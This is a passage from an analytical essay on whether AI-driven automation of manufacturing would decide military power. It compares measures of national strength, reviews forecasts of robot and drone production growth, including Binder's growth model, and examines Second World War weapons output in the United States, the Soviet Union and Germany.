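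Gross domestic product (GDP) is a simpler measure, but it counts restaurant meals as well as steel. Manufacturing value added (the value of factory output minus the materials and services used to make it) fits Binder's argument better. Military spending measures what a government already pays for. *The Business of War and the Mismeasurement of Military Might*, a polemical essay from Economics from the Top Down, argues that military spending overstates American power because high wages and profits absorb so much of the money. Income per head in the United States is about six times China's, so the same budget employs about six times as many people in China. Automation would reduce this advantage.

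The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that most of these measures overstate the power of large, poor countries because they count everything a country produces without subtracting what it uses to feed, police and protect its population. Beckley roughly estimates what is left by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. In the nineteenth century, China lost the Opium Wars despite having a much larger economy than Britain, a result that fits Beckley's measure better than it fits GDP.

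The measure would work badly in an automated world. If two countries had identical robot factories but one had half as many people, the less populous one would score twice as high, even though both could build the same number of weapons.

| Measure | China | United States | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINC, 2016 | about 23% of the world total | about 13% | China |
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2025 | about $19 trillion | about $31 trillion | United States |
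| GDP adjusted for local prices, 2025 | about $41 trillion | about $31 trillion | China |
| Manufacturing value added | over a quarter of the world total | about a sixth | China |
| Military spending, 2024 | about $314 billion | about $997 billion | United States |
| GDP × GDP per head, 2025 | 1 | about 10 at market rates, 2.3 at local prices | United States |

The GDP figures are from the International Monetary Fund, and the military spending figures are from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. China leads on measures that count people or physical output, while the United States leads on those that count money at market exchange rates or wealth per person. Local prices are a better guide than market exchange rates for weapons a country makes at home from its own parts.

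These measures have a weak record of predicting who wins wars. Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel found in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019) that relative CINC scores predict the outcomes of military disputes barely better than guessing. The political scientist Stephen Biddle found in *Military Power* (2004) that standard measures of material strength did little better than a coin toss for twentieth-century wars. Beckley's measure did better than GDP or CINC in his own tests, which cover two centuries. Manufacturing value added can't be tested fairly, because comparable figures for most countries go back only about 50 years and there have been too few wars between industrial powers in that time.

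Most disputes are threats or skirmishes that end without a winner, so their record is weaker evidence than it looks. The manufacturing view is mainly about long wars in which both sides commit everything they have. The Allies won the largest of those, the Second World War, with roughly twice the Axis powers' combined GDP in 1942 and about three times by 1944.

Governments also differ in how much of their wealth they turn into arms. *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* (Castillo, Lowell and colleagues, 2001) covers five great powers between 1870 and 1939. France, Germany and the United States industrialized rapidly before the First World War without spending a dramatically larger share of output on their armed forces, while Japan's share more than doubled. Fear of other states was a driving factor in 12 of the 15 episodes it examines. A country with automated factories might therefore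 stay lightly armed until it felt threatened, and could then rearm very quickly.

### How armies fight

Biddle himself explains who wins by force employment, the way an army uses its troops and weapons. Since the First World War, firepower has been deadly enough to quickly destroy anything in the open. The armies that cope best follow what Biddle calls the modern system. Attackers move in small groups from cover to cover while supporting fire keeps the enemy from shooting back. Defenders spread out in depth and hold back reserves to meet a breakthrough. More or better weapons help mainly against an enemy who fails to do these things.

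Biddle compares two offensives. In March 1918 the Germans had few tanks and only about as many troops as the Allies along the whole Western Front, but they broke through a shallow British defence. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had. The German defences were deep, and the British lost hundreds of tanks without breaking through.

In September 2022 Ukrainian troops broke through thin Russian lines near Kharkiv and retook thousands of square kilometres within weeks. In the summer of 2023, with more Western armour, they attacked deep minefields and trenches backed by reserves, and gained little. Biddle used the contrast between the two offensives to argue that new technology had not revolutionized the war.

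The war has changed since 2023 because drones now find and attack even small groups moving under cover, which weakens the defences on which the modern system relies. Dougherty (2026), in *Achieving Breakthrough*, compares the problem of moving against masses of robots to that of 1914, when armies built for movement dug in within months. Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, argues that drone swarms can make attacks work again, provided commanders have a clear concept for using them. This is close to Biddle's view, since it means the swarm alone isn't enough.

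Russia's economy was about nine times the size of Ukraine's before the invasion, and Russia has still not won after almost five years. But Ukraine has received weapons, money and parts from countries whose combined economies are many times larger than Russia's, so the war is weaker evidence against the manufacturing view than it first appears.

Transformative AI could weaken Biddle's argument by making skill easy to copy. Training a competent infantry battalion takes years, while software that has learned good tactics can run on every robot in a fleet. If both sides had equally good software, numbers could matter more than they do now, but a side with much better software might win with fewer machines.

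### Wars the stronger producer did not win

The United States could outproduce its opponents in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan many times over, but won none of those wars outright. The Soviet Union also failed in Afghanistan. Steckler compares Vietnam, where hundreds of thousands of attack sorties were a notoriously poor measure of success, with the war in Iran, where faster AI-assisted strikes brought no strategic success. Producing more bombs would not have changed that, because the difficulty was turning destroyed targets into Iranian concessions.

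Supporters of the manufacturing view can fairly reply that North Vietnam's heavy weapons came largely from Soviet and Chinese factories, so American industry was competing with theirs too. These wars were also limited. The United States never mobilized for Vietnam as it had for the Second World War, and it left partly because voters would not accept more casualties. Robots would ease that pressure by reducing the attacker's casualties. But they would not make the defender give up, and they might encourage governments to start more wars that firepower cannot settle.

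### Nuclear weapons, cyber attack and better technology

An interception rate that would be excellent against drones would be disastrous against nuclear weapons. If a defence stops 90 percent of 500 Shahed drones, the 50 that get through do serious but limited damage, whereas 50 out of 500 nuclear warheads could destroy 50 cities. A country with a much smaller industry can therefore deter an invasion, as long as enough of its warheads would survive an attack.

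Nuclear deterrence still leaves plenty of room for conventional war. India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought in 1999 and again in 2025, and Ukraine occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024 without provoking a nuclear strike. Manufacturing could decide wars like these, in which neither side thinks the stakes justify nuclear retaliation. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead in AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, vast numbers of underwater drones might track missile submarines while cheap interceptors shot down any missiles that were launched. But the threatened state could probably see such a fleet being built, and would have a reason to strike before it was ready.

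A cyber attack could disable an entire fleet of drones if they all run the same software, and building more of them would not help. Using several designs would limit the damage but make mass production harder. The RAND study predicts that AI will favour defenders in the long run by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws, though an AI system that guards a network also becomes a target.

A large technological lead can also outweigh numbers. In 1991, Iraq lost about 97 tanks for each one the coalition lost. If the two sides had roughly equal numbers and that ratio measured effectiveness, the square law implies that Iraq would have needed about ten times as many tanks to fight to a draw. An industry that doubled its output every year would grow tenfold in a little over three years. But Biddle doubts that technology alone explains the Gulf War, because Iraqi troops prepared their positions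 badly. A larger army with the same faults might have lost ten times as many tanks.

Having more weapons does not help if they can no longer reach their targets. Russia is testing jet-powered drones that fly at 400 to 500 kilometres an hour, and DroneXL reported in March 2026 that no interceptor drone then in use could catch them. If Russia fields them in quantity before Ukraine has a faster interceptor, much of Ukraine's interceptor stock will be useless against them, and the value of its factories will depend on how quickly they can switch to a new design.

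## How fast could robot and drone production grow?

Output that doubles every year, as in Binder's scenario, would far outpace recent growth. The number of industrial robots working in factories worldwide took six or seven years to double. Output of some newer machines is growing much faster, but from a very low base.

### Output today

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how many robots of five kinds the world made in 2025. The doubling times come from the trend since 2022.

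| Machine | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

Ukraine budgeted for 9 million drones in 2026, more than half of the world's estimated output in 2025.

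Industrial robot installations show no sign of explosive growth. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11 percent more than in 2024. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029, a pace that would double annual installations about every ten years.

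Counts of humanoids differ because market researchers disagree about what to include. Counts for 2025 range from 13,000 in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026) to 18,000 in Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* gives over 22,000, and Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) gives nearly 25,000.

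*China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report with a much higher count, more than 40,000 from China alone. This looks too high unless it includes simpler machines, because AgiBot, the largest maker in the other counts, had built only 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (Global Times, 2026).

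The growth rates are less uncertain than the totals. Counterpoint reported that shipments rose nearly 300 percent in a year, which means they almost quadrupled, doubling about every six months. Gasgoo's figure of 432 percent implies a doubling about every five months. Humanoid output therefore kept up its earlier pace through the middle of 2026.

### What humanoids do now

Few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint Research finds that more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Another 13 percent, or roughly 2,900 robots worldwide, went to manufacturing, and 5 percent went to warehouses. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 percent, which fits Counterpoint's figures only if "commercial" includes work such as paid performances.

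The Chinese industry report describes routine, large-scale use, but *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) describes robots on trial factory lines. Denain and Rivière judge that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work, and the Stanford count in which robots failed nine out of ten everyday tasks supports their judgment. They therefore distrust the six-month doubling time. Laboratories and event organizers can buy only a limited number of robots, and further growth depends on whether the machines become useful.

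Binder cites older tools as evidence that hardware isn't what holds robots back. People have handled radioactive material through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a simple split hook. Crude hardware can evidently do skilled work under good control. But remote-controlled arms have been useful mainly in places where a person could not go, so their history doesn't show that they would be fast or cheap enough for an ordinary assembly line. Developers train new control software on recordings of people operating robots remotely, so the robots that firms buy to produce this data may help later robots reach the necessary speed and cost.

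### A surge run by people

Denain and Rivière ask how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and buyers wanted as many as factories could make. They assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run production, so their estimates leave out robots building robots and superintelligent AI directing the work.

One estimate starts with earlier surges in demand, such as those for American fighters and Soviet tanks in the Second World War. In the cases judged most comparable, sudden demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. World drone output now grows by about 29% a year, a growth factor of 1.29. Multiplying that factor by 1.4 gives 1.8, or a doubling about every 14 months. The overall estimate is a doubling time of 10 to 16 months for robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots, and 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds.

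The only drone surge among their examples was slower than this. World output of first-person-view drones, which pilots steer through an onboard camera, grew by a factor of 1.11 a year before the war in Ukraine and 1.32 a year after it began. The annual growth factor therefore rose only 1.19-fold, and applying that increase to today's drone output would give a doubling time of about 20 months. But the world average may understate what a country at war can do, since production of these drones started in small workshops and passed 2 million a year.

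Denain and Rivière also look at factories and parts, because we can't tell from past surges what would run short this time. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. They think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money isn't a constraint, while a new plant in most Western countries takes at least two years. Converting an existing American car plant can take six to ten months. Until new capacity opens, output of humanoids and quadrupeds can't rise far above its present trend. Drone production can grow sooner because it doesn't need purpose-built factories.

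Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or some twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building the plants would take about 40,000 construction workers, and running them would then take 40,000 to 120,000 people. The floor space figure is a rough guess based on RoboFab, an American humanoid factory that makes at most 500 robots a year against a target of 10,000. Car plants produce about as many vehicles per square foot as the estimate assumes for robots. If the estimate is roughly right, a large industrial country could staff its first wave of robot factories entirely with people.

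Most robot parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of them. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, often for the elbows. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. If nobody else bought any, the supply of each type would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025.

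Fewer robots could be built if their designs became more elaborate. Tesla's latest Optimus has about 50 actuators, or motorized joints, in each hand, and if other makers copied it, each robot could need three times as many reducers. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, because they need precision in micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and think a demand shock could increase it 10- to 30-fold.

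They combine these limits in a scenario where demand jumps at the end of 2027. The table gives the yearly production rate the world might reach by the end of 2030.

| Machine | Clearly achievable | Plausible but harder | Needs unusual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

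Historical growth rates alone would have given 10 to 30 million humanoids. The lower figures account for the time makers would spend on new factories and reducers, which leaves only about two years of full-speed production. Drone makers are most likely to run short of propellers and perhaps chips. Making a billion drones a year would be difficult for the whole world on this timetable, though some think China alone could do it.

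The drone estimates are the most relevant to military power in the next few years. Armies already buy drones by the million, and a war or an arms race could sharply increase demand. Humanoid robots would have to become much more capable before anyone wanted millions of them.

### Robots that build robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, considers what might happen after AI overtakes people at cognitive work. It predicts that physical production would follow more slowly. A developer can copy a finished AI system millions of times, but building millions of robots would take years even from a perfect design. The note divides the growth in physical production into three stages.

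In the first stage, AI directs human labour. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch them, advise them as they work and coordinate whole factories. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

- more productive workers: about 2 times
- better-run organizations: about 3 times
- office workers moving to manual jobs: about 2 times

These factors multiply to 12, roughly matching "about ten", but each is a guess. *The AI Industrial Explosion* is more cautious about how much good management can add. It says in its third part that a plant at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs, and that AI could close only about a third of the gap between strong and weak plants. Extra workers also need machines to work with. A tenfold gain therefore looks too high, but even a twofold gain would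 matter to a country at war, which would not have to wait for better robots to achieve it.

The second stage is autonomous robot factories, in which AI-controlled robots and other machines would do every job needed to make more of themselves. A network of factories could do this together, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Forethought expects the number of robots to double in about a year at first, and reaches this figure in two ways.

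One estimate compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers produced value equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to reproduce that capital. Running the factories day and night under better management could cut this to a year or less. A second estimate starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, which would pay for itself in five months. Rapid growth in the number of robots would also require new factories, which raises the estimate to between one and two years, though free AI labour in design and management might bring it back to about one.

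Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with the comparison of output and capital, so its agreement with Binder's doubling time isn't independent confirmation.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought guesses, based on learning curves in other industries, that the robot population would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger things. Forethought suggests that machine populations might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit-fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These examples show that physics allows complicated organisms to reproduce quickly, but they are not evidence that anyone could design a machine that reproduces that quickly and also builds tanks.

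### Binder's growth model

Binder replaces these rough comparisons with detailed records of how American industry works. The calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* has four steps:

1. Take the official input-output tables for 398 industries, which give, for example, the dollars of steel and electronics that go into each dollar of cars.
2. Add the buildings and machines that each industry must own to produce a dollar of output a year, and how quickly they wear out.
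3. Replace every worker with computing power and, for physical jobs, a share of a robot.
4. Assume that the economy reinvests everything it makes, and find the fastest rate at which all industries can grow together.

The result is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it. In symbols:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's yearly output and g is the growth rate. A holds the inputs production uses up, D the goods that replace worn-out equipment, and B the equipment each industry needs to own. Everything the economy makes therefore becomes an input, a replacement or an addition to its equipment.

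A simple example is an economy with just two industries, steel and machines, where labour is free. A machine in a steelworks makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a workshop builds two new machines a year, each from 10 tonnes of steel. A fifth of all machines wear out every year.

Suppose the economy has 100 machines and divides them equally. In a year, fifty make 1,000 tonnes of steel, and the other fifty turn it into 100 new machines. Twenty of these replace worn-out machines and 80 add to the stock, so the growth rate is 0.8 a year. Growth compounds during the year because new machines immediately start helping to build more. The doubling time is therefore ln 2 ÷ 0.8 years, or about 10.4 months.

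No other division of the machines gives faster growth. If 80 machines make steel and only 20 build machines, the economy gets 40 new machines a year and a growing surplus of steel. Twenty of the new machines are replacements, so the total rises by 20, a growth rate of 0.2.

For the real tables, Binder's main growth rate is 0.788 a year, a doubling time of about 10.6 months. Binder assumes that plants run around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance. At the hours factories work today, the rate is 0.56 and the doubling time about 15 months. Data from other rich countries give similar rates.

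### Chips and the cost of replacing workers

The model assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that a server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of a data centre, can replace more than a hundred workers. If robots cost ten times as much and each worker's replacement needs ten times the computing power, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and the doubling time rises to 18 months. Binder wrote in August that a tenfold increase in these costs would not slow growth significantly, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

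The computing estimate could be off by more than a factor of ten, because it rests on a guess about how much computation matches a human brain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a plausible range for that amount that spans a factor of 10,000. If replacing a worker took 100 times as much computing as Binder assumes, the $425,000 server would replace about one person. Binder expects any such problem to be temporary, because the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling quickly.

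Critics also doubt that the world could double its output of advanced chips every year, however much it spent. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that it could make up for slow construction by expanding the chip industry early. But extra spending may not speed up such a complex industry much, and a new chip plant takes a long time to commission after it is built. Binder has not studied the industry in detail, and the tables could hide a bottleneck inside a broader sector. The limit might also appear only after several doublings.

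A shortage of the best chips would slow factory automation more than drone assembly. The Russian drones that choose their own targets run on cheap, widely sold computers.

### Delays, depletion and consumption

Binder also examines how several other obstacles would affect the growth rate. The doubling times below are calculated from the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and all assume that plants run around the clock.

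| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 0.79 | 10.6 months |
| Buildings become useful after a one-year lag | 0.60 | 14 months |
| Buildings become useful after a two-year lag | 0.49 | 17 months |
| Oil and gas extraction needs five times the capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Solar panels and batteries replace fossil fuels | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Six-month lag for buildings, one month for equipment, and dearer mining and energy | 0.59 | 14 months |
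| The same, with consumption | 0.32 | 26 months |

The lag is about half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually and the last ones go in shortly before the factory is finished. A one-year lag therefore corresponds to a factory that takes two years to build.

Delays reduce growth by a larger proportion in a faster-growing economy. In a simple one-industry version of the model, g = a × e^(−gτ), where g is the growth rate, a is the growth rate without delays and τ is the lag in years. If a is 0.8, a one-year lag cuts growth to 0.49. With the same lag, an industry twice as productive, with a at 1.6, grows at 0.75. Delays therefore matter for the estimate in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where Binder argues that production methods suited to cheap robot labour could bring the doubling time down to four to eight months. These methods would do without offices,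 use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and revive older processes that need more labour and less equipment. The estimate assumes that AI shortens construction times to the fastest on record and that regulation causes no delay.

Binder calculates that metal supply would hardly slow growth. Poorer ores might double or triple the equipment needed to mine copper, but mining is a small part of the economy. Oil is a bigger problem, since building four times today's capital would use most of what remains. Coal could last much longer, but burning so much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. Switching to nuclear power would give a growth rate of 0.50, slightly higher than solar power with batteries.

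Consumption makes the largest difference in the table. The main case assumes that all the extra output goes into more factories and none is consumed. The last row instead uses a standard economic model of how much people choose to save. Binder thinks competition would push saving higher, and estimated in August that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

### Tasks that people still do

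Most economists expect AI to add no more than a few percentage points to economic growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats this as an implicit forecast that full automation won't happen, and concedes that the forecast may be right.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, explain how partial automation could hold back growth. They describe production as a chain of tasks that can't easily substitute for one another, so the weakest links limit total output. They conclude from the historical record that automation raises productivity mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Any task that stays with people keeps improving slowly, and it limits output more as the other tasks speed up.

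Binder replies that workers displaced by machines could do the remaining tasks. Suppose building a drone takes twenty equal tasks and machines become able to do nineteen of them. If all the displaced workers move to the last task, output can rise twentyfold before labor runs short. If output doubled every year, a twentyfold rise would take a little over four years, and Binder expects AI to be able to do the last task by then.

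The reply works only if workers can move to the tasks that haven't been automated. If the last such task takes years of training and nobody can transfer to it, output doesn't rise, because the same few specialists still limit it. But many of the jobs that seem hardest to automate, such as babysitting and legal work, are irrelevant to an economy that makes machines. The tasks that could stop its growth are in construction, machining and assembly.

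### The first few years

An annual doubling would begin only some time after AI became capable enough, because too much of today's equipment is in the wrong industries. The economy resembles the two-industry example when 80 machines make steel and only 20 build machines. In the fastest-growing economy that *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes, machinery makes up 17.1 percent of output and construction 19.5 percent, compared with 1.1 and 4.7 percent in the United States today. Houses and shops are of little use for making robots, and even tearing them down for materials would save only a few months.

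In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years, then again in another two. Electricity takes longer to expand than machinery because power stations are expensive and the industry is already large. Robot output in the model grows from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. This roughly matches what Denain and Rivière consider possible after a demand shock, although they assume human workers.

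Physical goods would become more expensive at first, as investors competed for machine tools and builders. Binder thinks factories might even employ more people during the boom. Arms makers would bid for the same machine tools, so weapons could also cost more in those years unless a government gave its arms plants priority.

Firms might take years to adopt the technology. Binder considers such a delay negligible compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That may be reasonable when forecasting the world economy, but the delay matters when comparing rival states, because a two-year lead could quadruple a country's relative output.

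Regulation could slow growth or prevent it. Binder accepts that rules will cause delays but doubts that they could stop automation everywhere, because any country that allowed it would soon be much richer than its neighbours. In an interview with Moorhouse, Binder argues that competition makes restraint hard to sustain. This argument is most convincing for close rivals such as the United States and China, because a country far ahead of everyone else could slow down without losing its lead.

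Rivals would also have to choose between weapons and growth. Drones, unlike machine tools, produce nothing, so in the model weapons count as consumption. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one of them spends half of its surplus on arms. After two years, the other has about twice the industry and can outbuild its rival from then on, but it has had far fewer weapons in the meantime.

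## How fast did weapons production grow in the Second World War?

The Second World War is the best-documented case of large industrial economies putting weapons ahead of almost everything else. The main combatants typically doubled their output of aircraft and tanks every one to two years. Binder projects a similar pace for automated factories, but the wartime growth came largely from diverting existing resources and soon levelled off.

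The Soviet and German figures below come from *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (Harrison, 2000). Most of the American figures come from *The economics of World War II*, also by Harrison, an economic historian. The American tank figures for 1940 and 1941 come from History Learning Site and exclude self-propelled guns, which the other tank figures include.

| Output in thousands | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Average doubling time |
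|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American combat aircraft | no figure | 1.4 in December | 24.9 | 54.1 | 74.1 | 15 months (1942–44) |
| Soviet combat aircraft | 8.3 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 29.9 | 33.2 | 24 months |
| German combat aircraft | 6.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 | 20 months |
| American tanks | 0.3 | 4.1 | 27.0 | 38.5 | 20.5 | 5 months (1940–43) |
| Soviet tanks | 2.8 | 6.6 | 24.7 | 24.0 | 29.0 | 14 months |
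| German tanks | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 18.3 | 16 months |

Output changed more suddenly than the averages show. Soviet tank output almost quadrupled in 1942 and grew little after that. American tank output grew fastest, but it started from 300 tanks, and it nearly halved in 1944, when the army needed fewer tanks. Growth from such a small base is a poor guide to later growth, and the same is true of humanoid robots today. The table also counts a four-engined bomber and a small fighter as one aircraft each, so it understates American aircraft production.

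### A shift that could happen only once

Military spending rose from about 2 percent of American output in 1940 to 45 percent in 1944, while the economy grew by 59 percent. Together, these changes amount to a roughly 36-fold rise in military spending (22.5 × 1.59), nearly all of it from the larger share. From 45 percent, the share could have doubled only once more before nearing 100 percent. In Binder's model, growth comes from building more machines, so it could continue for longer.

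The closest wartime equivalent to Binder's machine-building economy is metalworking, which made most weapons and the tools for making them. Ristuccia and Tooze (2013), in *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, find that American metalworking output rose 4.5-fold between 1939 and 1943, doubling about every 22 months. Part of this growth was recovery from the Depression, since output in 1939 was still below its 1929 level. Growth slowed to 2 percent in 1944. German metalworking output, already high in 1939, took five years to double.

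Harrison describes the levelling off with a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape:

y = k / (1 + e^(a + bt))

Here y is war production relative to its peak, t is time in years, k is the ceiling and a fixes the timing of the rise. The steepness b is negative, and while output is far below the ceiling, it grows at a rate of −b per year. Harrison's estimates of b are about −1.8 for the United States and −1.3 for the Soviet Union, which imply early doubling times of about five and six months. The growth rate halves by the time output reaches half the ceiling, then falls towards zero. Germany's output rose too gradually to fit the curve.

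An automated economy that went to war could make the same shift from civilian goods to weapons, which would add to the gains from its underlying growth. The size of this addition would depend on how many of its factories were still making civilian goods.

### The Soviet Union

Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and soon overran much of its west, where a large part of Soviet industry stood. The Soviet government moved factories east by rail to the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia. *Military production during World War II*, an encyclopedia article, gives the number of factories moved as 2,500. Another common count is about 1,500, which covers mainly larger plants moved in 1941. Moving a factory saved its machine tools, which would have taken longer to replace than the building.

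By the last quarter of 1942, Soviet war production was within 5 percent of its peak. German production did not start to level off until 18 months later. The Soviet Union did this with an industrial workforce about the same size as Germany's and with lower output per worker, which estimates cited by Harrison put at anywhere from at most 40 percent to about 80 percent of the German level. But it had spent the 1930s building heavy industry. Its stock of equipment and buildings in metallurgy and machine-building grew more than eightfold between 1928 and 1940, and in 1940 it made about twice as many metal-cutting machine tools as Germany did.

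Harrison attributes the Soviet lead to mass production. Soviet commanders accepted less variety and fewer improvements in exchange for large numbers of cheap, sturdy weapons. At the start of 1944, German factories were making 18 types of tank and armoured vehicle, while Soviet factories were making six. For artillery the figures were 26 and five. One Soviet plant built about 15,000 Il-2 ground-attack aircraft, more than a tenth of all Soviet aircraft made during the war.

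The evidence for this explanation is partly indirect, since Harrison reaches it by ruling out the alternatives. Soviet production was also less uniform than its reputation suggests. The eight longest production runs accounted for three-fifths of Soviet aircraft, but the other 62 runs averaged only 900 aircraft each. Even so, the comparison weakens the idea that the state with the better industrial base will automatically build more weapons, because output also depends on what its army agrees to buy.

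The surge left less for civilians, as the military share of Soviet national income rose from 17 percent in 1940 to 61 percent in 1942, the largest two-year shift of any major power. Output per worker in engineering and metalworking reached about 2.5 times its 1940 level in 1942, but output per hour rose only 1.8-fold, so people were working roughly a third more hours. Farms could spare few workers, because feeding the country even poorly took nearly three-fifths of the workforce. The government moved people from farms into industry and soon had to send some back.

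Foreign aid helped to sustain this effort. Through Lend-Lease, its wartime aid programme, the United States sent the Soviet Union roughly 400,000 trucks and jeeps, as well as food, metals and railway equipment. Most of this aid arrived after 1942, too late to explain the first surge in weapons production. Harrison's *Soviet National Accounting for World War II* lists outside resources among the factors that relieved the economy in 1943. Imported trucks also let Soviet vehicle plants concentrate on tanks.

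### Germany's "armaments miracle"

Albert Speer became Germany's armaments minister in February 1942. His ministry's index of weapons output had more than tripled by July 1944, despite heavier Allied bombing, and many observers called this a miracle. The usual explanation was that Speer cut the number of weapon types, made firms share their methods and replaced cost-plus contracts with fixed prices. Under a cost-plus contract, a firm's profit is a percentage of its costs, so it gains nothing by reducing them.

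Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005), in *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, checked this account against auditors' reports on seven firms that made up about half of the aircraft industry. They found the index flawed because it started from two unusually weak months and counted repaired equipment and weapons from occupied countries. The important reforms in aircraft production also came before Speer. The aviation ministry introduced fixed prices in 1937, and in 1938 it ordered firms to concentrate on a few designs, above all the Ju 88 bomber.

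Each Ju 88 took about 100,000 hours of work in October 1939 and 15,317 in August 1941. By 1943, the lead firm, Junkers, needed about 7,000. Output per worker at the seven firms grew by 17.3 percent a year in 1938 and 1939, but by less than 4 percent a year in 1942 and 1943, when Speer was in charge.

Aircraft output nevertheless grew faster under Speer than before, as the table shows. Budraß and colleagues attribute this mainly to more equipment and more workers, many of them forced to work. At Heinkel's plant in Oranienburg, prisoners from a nearby concentration camp made up 11 percent of manual workers in September 1942 and 53 percent in March 1944. At Junkers, foreign civilians were more than a third of all employees. German industry was also turning from bombers to fighters, which are smaller, so production grew less than the number of aircraft did.

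The most dramatic rise came in 1944, when monthly German aircraft output rose from 1,323 in February to 3,538 in September. The historian Adam Tooze examines it in *Disintegration*, a chapter of *The Wages of Destruction*. Speer's ministry had just gained control of aircraft production and claimed the credit, but much of the increase up to July must have come from earlier decisions, because even a simple fighter took six months to make from raw material. In 1943 the Air Ministry had obtained about 560,000 more workers and started to expand engine production. The new managers imposed a 72-hour week, provided extra materials and used extreme violence. At least 20,000 people died at the Flossenbürg concentration camp and its satellites, which supplied fighter parts.

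*The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II* (Scherner and Streb, 2016) extends the argument to the whole arms industry and finds no break in 1942. German tank output fits this conclusion, since it grew by 60 to 70 percent every year from 1940 to 1944. The evidence on productivity is less settled. In an older series that Harrison uses, output per munitions worker fell by a quarter between 1939 and 1941 and then doubled by 1944, while the aircraft firms' audits show steady gains before 1942. Harrison still thinks Speer's reforms only returned war production to its earlier trend.

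Changing designs could undo years of progress. Heinkel switched from building whole bombers to Ju 88 wings in 1940, then to a new bomber in 1942, and its productivity fell both times. Another firm, Henschel, had almost finished preparing to build a new heavy fighter when the ministry told it to go back to the Ju 88.

### The United States and Willow Run

American factories began adopting the technology for mass production decades before the war. *Engines of power* describes how electric motors went from under 5 percent of the installed power in American manufacturing in 1899 to 55 percent in 1919, and treats this change as a condition for mass production. The government also began ordering weapons well before the country entered the war. In May 1940, while Germany was invading France, Roosevelt set a target of 50,000 aircraft. The country built about twice that number in 1944 alone, although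 two leading economists, Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets, had thought it lacked the capacity to meet the target.

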